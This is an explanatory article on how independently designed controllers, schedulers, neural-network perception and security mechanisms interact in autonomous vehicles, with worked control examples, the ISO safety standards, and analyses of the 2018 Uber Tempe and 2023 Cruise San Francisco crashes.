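# Safety of autonomous systems built from independently designed controllers, schedulers, learned components and security subsystems

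## What are the parts of an autonomous system, and what does each need from the others?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a warehouse robot, that moves under computer control, with little or no human help. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, software uses the measurements to estimate where the machine is and how it is moving, a controller computes a command, and a motor or brake carries it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes the measurements that the next command depends on.

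The loop has four kinds of part, usually designed by different people. The controller is the formula or program that turns an estimate into a command. The scheduler decides which program runs on a processor and when. Learned components, mostly neural networks trained on examples, turn camera pictures and other raw data into estimates. Security mechanisms keep outsiders from reading, forging or altering the data that passes between the other parts. Xu, Hobbs and colleagues give this list in *Certifiable and Efficient Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Design* and tie each kind of part to one property of the loop: schedulers determine the timing that controllers experience, learned components the accuracy of the estimates, and security the integrity of estimates and commands, meaning that they arrive as the sender sent them.

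A self-driving car can also be divided into modules along the flow of data. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists six: raw data processing, perception, localization, prediction of what other road users will do, planning, and vehicle control. The four-part list is better suited to tracing how problems spread, because it sorts the parts by whether their output may be late, inaccurate or forged. But it has no separate category for prediction or planning, so it doesn't cover a car that plans a bad route on time and from good data.

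### One cycle of a lane-keeping car

*Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulated car that keeps itself in the middle of a 4 m lane at 72 km/h, steering by a single forward-facing camera. The car's state is the set of quantities that, together with the commands, determines how it will move next. Here the state is four numbers: the distance from the centre line, the angle between the car and the lane, and the rate at which each is changing. The command is the angle of the front wheels.

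A digital controller works in steps, and the time between steps is called the sampling period. In Lee's model it is 0.01 s, during which the car travels 20 cm. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe the choice of period as a compromise, since it must be short enough to capture the machine's movement but long enough for the processor to finish its work. The camera delivers 40 pictures a second, so a controller running at the model's sampling period would get a new picture only every second or third step.

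A neural network estimates the car's angle from each picture and produces a map of the lane, which ordinary code uses to calculate the distance to the centre line. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model of the car, supplies the two rates of change. The estimation error is the difference between the true state and the estimate. If the car is 30 cm left of the centre and the estimate is 25 cm, the error is 5 cm, and the controller will steer as if the car were 25 cm off. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), learned estimates of a car's distance from its intended path can be worse in rain and fog.

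Lee tested how much error the loop can tolerate by multiplying both visual estimates by small random factors, redrawn at every step, and increasing their size until the car left its lane. With full road grip, the car left its lane at 2.0% on one test track and 2.3% on the other. This is surprisingly little error, and it was added to whatever error the network already made. A likely reason is that the filter has to infer sideways speed from successive positions, so a jump of 1 cm within 0.01 s looks like a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The figures apply only to this controller in this simulator, but they show that an estimate can look accurate to a person and still be too jittery for the controller that uses it.

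The simplest controller multiplies the estimated state by a fixed number, the feedback gain, and reverses the sign, so that a car too far left steers right. A higher gain makes the correction stronger. When the state has four numbers, the gain is a row of four numbers. Lee's more elaborate controller searches at every step for the best sequence of steering angles over the next 30 steps, about 6 m of road, and applies only the first angle.

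That search takes time on a processor that usually has other work to do. Engineers call each recurring computation a task, and its deadline is the time by which it must finish for the command to be useful in the intended period. Whether a task can always meet its deadline depends on its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given processor. This is hard to determine. Xu and colleagues point out that caches, pipelines and layers of memory make execution times vary widely, often with a long tail of rare slow runs, so a safe upper bound may be far above any time seen in ordinary operation. Lee reports average execution times of 4.21 ms for the version of the controller that drove the car and 7.35 ms for a version that stayed less than half a millimetre closer to the centre line in a separate numerical test. With a further delay of about 6.66 ms between command and movement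 in the simulator, he chose the faster version. That was a sensible choice, but a scheduler has to allow for the slowest run, which can't be determined from the average.

The finished command still has to reach the steering motor. In a production car it travels over an internal network that many small computers share, and an attacker who gets into one of them could send steering commands too. Message authentication guards against this. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver, which holds the same key, repeats the computation and discards the message if the codes differ. A match shows that the message came from a holder of the key and that nobody changed it on the way. The check doesn't test whether the command is a good one, so a steering angle based on a bad estimate or a doctored road sign still passes.

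Intrusion detection watches the network for signs of an attack and catches some of what authentication misses. Ranjbar and colleagues describe two types. Signature-based detection compares traffic with known attacks. It is quick and raises few false alarms, but it fails against new attacks. Anomaly-based detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. The anomaly detectors they review are neural networks, so a security mechanism can also be a learned component, with errors of its own.

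At last the wheels turn, the car shifts in its lane, and the camera takes the next picture.

Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, measured how long such a cycle takes on a physical miniature car. The car sends camera pictures over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer. A neural network there chooses the steering and speed, and the command goes back to a small processor on the car. They timed 528 pictures from capture by the camera to the motor.

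| Stage | Median (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from camera to computer | 27.4 | 44.1 |
| Decoding the picture | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Waiting for the neural network to start | 13.0 | 74.8 |
| Running the neural network | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Command from computer to car | 3.4 | 234.6 |
| Command to motor | 7.4 | 45.0 |
| Whole path | 59.5 | 308.1 |

The rows do not sum to the last row because each is a separate statistic. The neural network takes only 2.5 ms. The picture waits five times as long for its turn, and the worst delays occur on the radio link.

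The car copes by running its most time-critical task, a loop that regulates wheel speed and steering 100 times a second, on an onboard processor separate from the camera's. The loop uses 1% of that processor's time. When no new command arrives, the car holds the last one, and after half a second a watchdog timer sets the speed to zero. The car had no collisions in twelve sessions, in large part because it moves slowly. At 0.15 m/s, it travels less than 5 cm during the longest delay in the table, whereas a car at 72 km/h would travel about 6 m.

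### What the parts need from one another

The controller needs the most from the other parts. Engineers commonly calculate its gain as if the estimate were exact and the command took effect at a known moment, and Ranjbar and colleagues note that vehicle controllers have historically treated their inputs as trustworthy. The controller depends on other parts to meet all three conditions.

The scheduler needs a worst-case execution time for every task, including the controller, the neural network and the cryptography, and each figure is only as accurate as the analysis that produced it. A learned component needs processor time and memory, with more of both to be more accurate, and it needs images that resemble those it was trained on. Security mechanisms need secret keys, processor time to compute and check their codes, and a record of normal traffic if they are to detect anomalies. In a small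 automotive computer, the control task may need that same processor time.

The parts depend on each other. If a team enlarges its neural network to give the controller a better estimate, the scheduler must fit in a longer task, and the estimate may reach the controller late.

### The loop with a single number

A car's state has four numbers, which is too many to follow by hand. The following example, made for this text and modelled on no real machine, has one:

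x[k+1] = 1.2x[k] + u[k]

u[k] = −0.55x̂[k]

The letter k counts sampling periods. The true state at the start of period k is x[k], which could be, for example, the distance from the centre of a lane, in arbitrary units, with 0 as the target. The command in that period is u[k]. The estimate of the state is x̂[k], read "x-hat", and the estimation error is the difference between x[k] and x̂[k]. The number 1.2 describes how the state changes without a command, and 0.55 is the feedback gain. The state starts at 1, and the safety limit is 1.5 in either direction.

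The example uses the standard form, which Xu and colleagues write as x[k+1] = Φx[k] + Γu[k], where Φ stands for the machine's own motion and Γ for the effect of the command. Here Φ is 1.2 and Γ is 1. The example leaves out the time needed to compute and send the command, which a real design has to account for.

Without control, u[k] is zero and the state grows by 20% a step, from 1 to 1.2, 1.44 and then 1.728. It passes the safety limit at the third step. A car with its steering fixed drifts less regularly, but this kind of growth is typical of machines that need constant correction, such as a robot balancing on two wheels.

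Now let every part be perfect. The estimate equals the true state, the command arrives on time, and nobody tampers with either. The second equation then fits into the first:

x[k+1] = 1.2x[k] − 0.55x[k] = 0.65x[k]

Each step multiplies the state by 0.65. It goes from 1 to 0.65, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.18, and after ten steps it is below 0.02.

### Reliable parts, stable loops and safe systems

"Reliable", "stable" and "safe" mean different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion about autonomous machines. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, such as meeting a task's deadlines or keeping an estimate within 5 cm of the truth. A control loop is stable if it settles back after a disturbance. A system is safe over a stated time if it stays within the limits its designers set.

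Reliable parts can form an unstable loop. Change the gain in the example from 0.55 to 0.1 and leave the rest perfect. Each step now multiplies the state by 1.1, so it grows, although the estimate is exact and every command arrives on time and unaltered. The loop is stable only for gains between 0.2 and 2.2, where the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. (The unstable version does stay inside the safety limit for four steps, which is why a claim of safety needs a stated time.)

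Nor does stability bring safety. Restore the gain of 0.55, and suppose that during the first step a gust of wind adds 0.9 to the state. The state becomes 0.65 + 0.9 = 1.55, which is over the limit. One step later it is 1.01, then 0.65. The loop has settled exactly as a stable loop should, and the machine has still been in the ditch. Lee's numerical tests contain a milder case. A controller without his correction for curves held a steady course through each bend, up to about half a metre from the centre line. (The sharper bend had a radius of 12.5 m, and taking it at 72 km/h would demand more than three times the grip of ordinary road tyres, so the half metre is no guide to real driving.)

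For this reason Xu and colleagues measure a distance instead of asking whether the system is stable. They compute the path the system would follow with perfect parts and compare it with the actual path at every step over a fixed number of steps. The largest gap is the deviation, and the system counts as safe if the deviation stays below the safety margin, the largest gap the designer accepts. In the gust example the state should have been 0.65 and was 1.55, a deviation of 0.9. Ranjbar and colleagues use a slightly different rule, a limit on the state itself, like the 1.5 above. The two rules can disagree, since a car may keep close to its ideal path and still hit a kerb if that path runs too near one.

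Measuring safety as a distance also allows for parts that sometimes fail. In *Certifiable and Efficient Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Design*, Xu and colleagues plot the ideal path of an electric steering system inside an envelope they call a safety pipe. They then add paths on which the control task misses some deadlines. All of these depart from the ideal path, but only some leave the pipe.

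## Why are the parts designed separately?

In conventional design, the control task is supposed to meet every deadline, so nobody asks which paths leave the safety pipe. Control engineers choose a sampling period and a deadline, then design the feedback gain assuming that every command will be ready in time. Embedded-systems engineers, who fit programs onto the machine's computers, have to make sure it is. For a lane-keeping car, the whole agreement might be "run this program every 10 ms and finish within 10 ms". The embedded engineers don't need to know how a car steers, and the control engineers don't need to know what else the processor does. Xu and colleagues call this a separation of concerns.

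### Two theories that meet at the deadline

The control engineers' half comes from sampled-data control, the theory of controllers that read measurements and change commands only at fixed instants. A car moves continuously, so its natural description is a differential equation, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. If the command stays constant between samples, the equation has an exact solution over one period T, and this gives the step-by-step form used earlier, x[k+1] = Φx[k] + Γu[k], with

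Φ = e^(AT) and Γ = ∫₀ᵀ e^(As) ds · B

The control engineers now need to know only the period T about the computer. In the one-number example, Φ was 1.2 and Γ was 1. Doubling the period changes them to 1.44 and 2.2 and lowers the highest stable gain from 2.2 to about 1.1. A programmer therefore cannot safely adjust the period later.

Computing a command also takes time. If a new command takes effect after a delay D, the old command acts for the first part of the period and the new one for the rest, so the equation needs a term for each. This is manageable when D is constant, but D varies on a busy processor. Xu and colleagues describe a remedy called Logical Execution Time, in which the computer always applies the command at the start of the next period, even if the computation finishes early. The delay is then always exactly one period, as long as the computation finishes within the period.

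The delay that provides this certainty makes the system harder to control. With a full period of delay and the same gain, the one-number example becomes x[k+1] = 1.2x[k] − 0.55x[k−1]. If no command is in force at the start, the state rises from 1 to 1.2, falls to 0.89, 0.41 and 0, and swings to −0.27 before it settles. Without the delay, it fell to 0.65 in the first step. The delay also shrinks the range of stable gains from 0.2–2.2 to 0.2–1. Control engineers who know about the delay can choose a gentler gain, and they need only a guarantee that the scheduler will meet the deadline.

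*Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) showed how to guarantee that tasks sharing a processor meet their deadlines. "Hard" means that no deadline miss is acceptable. The paper assumes that each task recurs at a fixed period, must finish before it next recurs, always takes the same time to run and doesn't depend on the other tasks. A task's utilization is its run time divided by its period. If the processor always gives priority to the task with the shortest period, n tasks are certain to meet all their deadlines when their utilizations add up to no more than n(2^(1/n) − 1), which is 83% for two tasks, 78% for three and about 69% for a large number. If it always runs the task with the nearest deadline instead, the deadlines are guaranteed up to a total utilization of 100%.

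In a made-up example, a car has a controller that needs 4 ms of processor time in every 10 and a neural network that needs 8 ms in every 25. Together they use 72% of the processor, so the utilization test guarantees that they fit. Adding message authentication, which needs 1 ms in every 10, raises the total to 82%. This is above the test's limit for three tasks, so the test can't determine whether they still fit, but a direct count shows that they do. In the worst case all three tasks start together, and the controller and the authentication take the first 5 ms of every 10. The network gets the other 5, so it finishes after 18 ms, before its deadline at 25.

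Nobody had to mention steering, roads or cameras in that calculation. It works for any three tasks with those run times and periods.

### The case for keeping the parts apart

Few people can both tune a steering controller and work out how a processor's cache affects a program's run time, and fewer can also train a neural network and design a cryptographic protocol. A stated deadline lets each specialist do good work without learning the other fields. It also lets a carmaker buy parts from different firms, which may not want to show each other their code, and lets a supplier sell the same part for many car models.

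Separation also makes proofs possible. A control task that runs 100 times in a second and may miss any of its deadlines has 2^100 possible patterns of hits and misses, or about 10^30. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody can check so many one by one. If misses are forbidden, only one pattern is left. Updates cause the same problem. Four parts with ten released versions each need 40 separate checks, but they form 10,000 combinations, and a team that trusted only whole-system analysis would have to cover them all every time a part changed.

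Finally, separation makes it clear who is responsible. If the embedded team promised 10 ms and the logged time is 14 ms, everybody knows who has to fix it. This also matters legally. According to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, German carmakers have to pay for damage if they can't prove that they developed the product by state-of-the-art methods. That is much easier to prove when every supplier can document its own part against a written requirement.

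These are strong reasons, and it's hard to imagine anyone building a modern car without designing at least some of its parts separately. Separate design depends on written requirements that capture everything one part needs from another.

### How the standards support the division

The best-known rules for this are in ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. No European regulation requires it, even for vehicle approval, but ZVEI notes that most contracts with electronics suppliers do. The standard grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest.

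ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a part before anybody knows which car will use it. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier of such a "safety element out of context" has no vehicle design to start from, so it writes down justified assumptions about the vehicle, including its timing constraints, and derives the part's safety requirements from them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* contains examples for a complete system, a hardware component and a software component. The part comes with a safety manual that lists the conditions under which it is safe to use. Recording the assumptions is an honest way to handle what the supplier doesn't know, but the buyer can check only the ones the supplier thought to write down.

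A second provision, "freedom from interference", deals with software of different grades on one computer. The standard lets developers either build all the software to the highest grade present or show that the lower-grade software can't disturb the higher-grade software through memory, timing, execution or the exchange of information (AUTOSAR, 2024). ZVEI says that building everything to the top grade takes more work and makes it hard to include bought-in software whose history nobody knows. It adds that keeping the grades apart complicates the design and slows the computer down each time it switches between them. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes common software specifications, supplies mechanisms for the separation but warns that engineers can still build unsafe systems with them.

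The second provision covers only cascading failures. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the 2011 definition, in which freedom from interference is the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement, and a cascading failure is one in which the failure of one element makes another fail. Haworth doubted that the definition was quite what its writers intended. It is a problem for closed loops because a part can do harm without failing. For example, a neural network that reports the lane centre 10 cm too far left has not failed if its specification allows 15 cm, and neither has the controller that follows it.

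ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 does, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". According to ISO, its scope excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO/SAE 21434 sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in vehicle electronics, "including their components and interfaces", in the words of the Indian version, BIS's *IS/ISO/SAE 21434* (2024). ISO/PAS 8800 addresses learned components and, according to ISO (2024), covers inadequate outputs as well as software and hardware errors in AI elements. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less settled than a full standard.

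All four have successors planned or under discussion:

| Document | Subject | Current edition | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctioning electronics | 2018 | Twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, dated from 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate specification or performance | 2022 | Working draft under study since 3 July 2026 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | 2021 | Work due to start in 2026 and take at least three years |
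| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | 2024 | Marked for revision on 10 February 2026 |

The cybersecurity schedule comes from *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025). Krzeszewski helps lead the working group, which plans to add guidance for suppliers who have only partial information about the vehicle. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the date for the new ISO 26262, with updates for artificial intelligence. Work on a technical report about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to particular automotive uses began on 2 June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

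The standards address some interactions between parts. The scope of ISO 26262 includes the interaction of electronic systems, and ISO lists requirements for "interfaces within distributed developments", meaning work split between companies, among the contents of Part 8. But suppose that fog makes a car's position estimate worse while a flood of forged messages keeps the processor busy and delays the steering command. The fog falls under ISO 21448, the forged messages under ISO/SAE 21434 and the late command under ISO 26262. Even if a team complies with each standard separately, someone still has to work out where the car will go when all three problems occur together.

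### What each part takes for granted

A part can fail the parts that depend on it in only a few ways. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists the ones analysts use for aircraft software: the output never comes, comes when it wasn't requested, comes too early, comes too late or has the wrong value. A monitor with a clock can catch a missing or late output. A wrong value is harder to catch, because the monitor needs an independent estimate of the right one.

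Learned components make this worse because nobody writes down in full what they should do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a conventional component has a written specification, while a learned one has a set of training examples, which can never include every possible input. One network meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, so it would have done well on any test where the bears also stood in snow.

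The table sets out what the designers of each part commonly assume about the others.

| Part | What its designers assume | What the other parts deliver | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Estimates are exact, commands take effect after a known delay, and nobody tampers with either | Estimates with errors that depend on weather and scene, some late commands, and genuine messages with bad contents | A watchdog timer can catch lateness and a plausibility check can catch a sudden jump. A small, steady error may go unnoticed until the car drifts |
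| Scheduler | No task exceeds its stated worst-case execution time, and the stated deadline is the one the machine needs | Run times with rare, very long cases, and deadlines chosen for an idealized machine | The operating system can catch an overrun. Only the control engineers could tell that a deadline was wrong |
| Learned component | The processor has room for the network, and the camera's pictures resemble the training pictures | A limited share of the processor, and pictures of unfamiliar things | A novelty detector, if there is one, though it makes mistakes too |
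| Security mechanism | The processor has time for every check, senders' data are correct, and recorded traffic is typical | Competition from control tasks, wrong estimates sent by genuine senders, and new traffic after an update | A timing monitor can catch late messages. Authentication can't catch a wrong estimate from a genuine sender |

The last column shows that lateness gets noticed, because engineers have long put clocks and watchdogs into these systems, but that wrong values from a part that is working as designed often go unnoticed. The team that made the part is badly placed to find these errors, since everything appears to be working from its point of view. In practice, whoever assembles the vehicle and tests it as a whole has to find them.

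### Three ways to ignore an imperfection

Engineers know that real parts are imperfect. When they leave the imperfections out of a calculation, they may be relying on any of three assumptions, and different evidence would disprove each one.

The simplest assumption is that there are no imperfections, so no task misses a deadline and the estimate equals the true state. Hard real-time scheduling aims to meet every deadline, and it succeeds if the run times it assumes are right. The assumption can't hold for perception. The National Academies' report says that learned perception "will never be perfect" and that designers have to account for this.

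Another is that the imperfections exist but a margin covers them. Xu and colleagues give the example of a "50% buffer" on processor utilization, which industry uses without formally understanding where the limit of safety lies. In the three-task example, adding 50% to every run time raises utilization from 82% to 123%, so the design needs a faster processor even though the expected runs would fit on the old one. The buffer also doesn't show which overruns are dangerous. Every deadline still holds if only the authentication takes twice as long, but if only the network task takes 50% longer, it misses its deadline. And a margin in milliseconds doesn't show how many centimetres the car will stray when something uses up that margin.

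The third assumption is that the imperfections are unrelated, so that two rarely occur together. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is late and one estimate in 1,000 is badly wrong. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a million periods, which at 100 periods a second is once in less than three hours of driving. But they may share a cause, such as a crowded street that gives the network more to process and makes errors more likely. If half of the late commands come with a bad estimate, the two coincide every 20 seconds on average. Part 9 of ISO 26262, as ISO (2018) summarizes it, requires an analysis of dependent failures, so engineers can't simply assume independence. But this part too leaves out nominal performance, so a bad estimate in a crowded street may not count as a failure.

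An engineer can accept one of these assumptions and reject the others. For example, a team with a generous timing margin may not have considered whether late commands and bad estimates occur together.

### From one computer per function to shared computers

All three were easier to defend when each function had its own computer. Xu and colleagues describe carmakers' rapid move away from "one function per ECU" (electronic control unit, one of the small computers in a car). When a braking program had its own unit, engineers had to bound only that program's run time. A program stuck in a loop elsewhere could not take the braking program's processor time, and the supplier could test the unit on a bench much as it would run in the car. The units still shared a network, so they were never completely separate, but one function could not affect another through a shared processor.

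On a shared processor, a small increase in one task's run time can delay its completion by much more. In the three-task example, a network that runs for 10 ms finishes after 20 ms. If it runs for 11 ms, it is still unfinished when the controller and the authentication start again, so it waits another 5 ms and finishes after 26 ms, 1 ms late. The controller still meets its own deadline every time, but it uses an older estimate than its designers expected. On a separate processor, the network would have finished after 11 ms, before its deadline.

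(Liu and Layland's other scheduler, which runs the task with the nearest deadline, would still fit all of this in. Its theory, too, needs run times that engineers can know in advance.)

Such extra milliseconds have also become harder to rule out. Modern processors have rare slow runs, so a guaranteed bound on running time may be too high for any affordable design to accommodate. A bound based on measurement is lower but may be wrong. Newer software platforms make this harder because they fix less of the schedule in advance.

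Neural networks also weaken the old assumptions. The more accurate ones take longer to run, and the graphics processors that commonly run them work most efficiently on large batches of pictures, while a control loop needs each picture processed as soon as it arrives. Engineers also can't easily tell how large a margin a network needs. Fenn and colleagues report that aviation has no broadly accepted method for working out how often a learned component will fail in a way that matters for safety. Cluzeau and colleagues claimed in 2020 to have found a method, but withheld the details from the public.

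The older cars were only partly modular, though. ZVEI notes that old software often tightly couples safety-related functions with others, and that separating them takes considerable redesign. Some of the trouble with shared computers comes from moving code onto them that was never cleanly separated. Methods that enforce isolation on a shared processor can restore part of what the separate boxes provided.

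### Wasteful or unsafe?

Xu and colleagues conclude that making every part close to perfect is needlessly expensive. In their example, four control tasks share a processor that can run only two of them in each period. Meeting every deadline would require twice the capacity. They show a repeating schedule on the existing processor in which two of the tasks meet two of every three deadlines and the other two meet one of every three. If all four machines stay within their safety margins on that schedule, adding a second processor wastes money. Ranjbar and colleagues similarly object to protecting each layer of a system against faults without regard to the others, which they say uses too much power, chip area and time for most embedded systems.

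The argument is sound but limited, as the four-task example is only an illustration and includes no prices. A manufacturer's savings would depend on how many misses its machines can tolerate and how much the extra analysis costs. A carmaker might reasonably pay for a faster chip to avoid a difficult proof, particularly if it would have to repeat the proof after every software update.

The argument from cost doesn't show that separate design is unsafe. If every deadline is met, every estimate stays within its stated error and the controller was designed for that error, the loop is as safe as its designers intended, even if they never spoke to each other. To show that separate design is dangerous, one has to show that real parts fall short of what the designers of other parts assumed, that nobody notices, and that the machine goes beyond its limits as a result. Xu and colleagues say that an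 overloaded processor may cause deadline misses and that these may make a system unsafe, especially if its control engineers assumed there would be none. These are only possibilities, and firmer conclusions can come only from accidents, experiments and calculations involving particular machines.

Both complaints can be true of the same car. Its owner may have paid for a processor that is idle most of the time, and the car may still leave its lane in fog, because spare processor time doesn't extend the camera's range.

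## Have failures between parts caused real accidents?

Failures between parts have helped cause real accidents, although other things also went wrong each time. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, even though its sensors had been detecting her for more than five seconds. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran over a woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m as it tried to pull over. Neither investigation found a broken component. The parts mostly worked as designed, and much of the harm arose from the information they passed to each other.

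### A car stuck in the middle of a turn

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a car with three functions that are each easy to program. A planner draws the path. A steering controller follows the path but turns the wheels only slowly at low speed, to protect the steering system. A safety system brakes hard if the car strays too far from the path and gets too close to an obstacle.

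The problem arises when the car has to turn tightly into traffic on a major road with a concrete barrier beside it. The planner plots a sharp bend, but the car is accelerating from a low speed and the controller can't turn the wheels fast enough, so the car runs wide towards the barrier. The safety system then brakes. The steering limit is even stricter at the lower speed, so the car still can't follow the bend, and it keeps accelerating and braking in the middle of the intersection.

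Braking usually helps a car through a sharp turn, because the wheels get more time to turn for each metre of road. Here the steering limit falls as the car slows, so braking helps only if the limit falls by a smaller proportion than the speed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the wheels can turn at 10° a second when the car is doing 2 m/s, which is 5° per metre. If the limit at 1 m/s is 6° a second, the wheels can turn 6° per metre, and slowing down helps. If the limit is 4° a second, they can turn only 4° per metre, and the car runs wider than it would have at 2 m/s.

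The same three programs can be safe or unsafe depending on one number. This fits an earlier analysis, cited by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, which found no inherent flaw in the software design and attributed the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters affecting the shape of the planned paths. In effect, the planner's designers had assumed that the car could follow any planned path, and the safety system's designers had assumed that braking always makes things safer. Giving the planner the steering limit as an input would be enough, without making any of the three programs better at its own job. The monograph names no vehicle and reports no crash, so the example is evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but not that it has caused an accident.

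### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated driving system installed by Uber was driving a Volvo XC90 at about 72 km/h along a lit road in Tempe. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the collision from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

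The first weak point lay between the software that classified objects and the software that predicted their paths. Predictions depended on an object's earlier positions and its class, which suggested where it was probably heading. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated objects of unknown class as stationary. It didn't assume that pedestrians intended to cross the road unless they were near a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement if the class stayed the same.

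This arrangement works if classes rarely change. In Tempe they changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
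| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car measured her position throughout, but until the last row of the table it did not predict that she would end up in front of it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner treated her as stationary and plotted a path around her, and 0.3 seconds later she had moved far enough to block that path.

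By then the woman was about 22 m away. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of more than 8 m/s². The police determined that the car could brake at about 9 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7. Uber had also programmed the car to suppress braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency that required harder braking than its limits allowed. The company worried about false alarms and expected the driver to deal with real emergencies. The system didn't alert the driver when the second began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber hadn't designed the system to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit the woman at 63 km/h.

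Removing that second of waiting might have helped less than it seems, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Braking at a full 7 m/s² from the moment the emergency began would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, but with that limit, reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had. A rough calculation that includes the limit gives an impact at about 50 km/h. That is still a worthwhile reduction, but the four seconds of wrong predictions before the wait mattered more.

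The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber dealt with interface problems between the two systems by disabling the Volvo's whenever Uber's was driving. According to the NTSB, both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the Volvo's brake module had no way to choose between braking commands from two sources.

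Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had a stake in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. Before Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it resolved the conflict between the two systems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which braking command would take priority. The Volvo system could then stay on.

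### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on a crash involving one of its cars, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk and threw her into the next lane, where the Cruise car was doing about 30 km/h. The Cruise car reached her 0.78 seconds after she landed. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and had barely slowed when it hit her and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, with the woman underneath.

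One-twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. After a collision, its software could either make an emergency stop and stay where it was or pull over to the outermost lane. It selected the second option because its collision detector had classified the crash as a side impact. The detector relied on the tracked position of whatever the car had hit, and that position was wrong. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that this was partly because the car's own body largely blocked its laser sensors' view of the space where the impact took place. The detector therefore depended on tracking when and where it was least likely to be accurate.

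Even with the wrong diagnosis, the car could have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to take it. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping place, and the car drove on at up to 12 km/h.

A wide-angle camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them. It finally stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the first contact, because a check unrelated to pedestrians detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Koopman notes that the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

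It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have, and that the car might not have either, even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking request 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point. Koopman uses the same calculation to argue that the car had time to stop. He is right about the physics, but she had only just landed in the lane at that point. A car reacting to her arrival would have had to recognise her instantly, so it realistically needed to react earlier.

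The Cruise car had the information to react earlier. Almost five seconds before it hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and for the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software compared each path only with the Cruise car's own, so here too one part produced useful information that no other part used.

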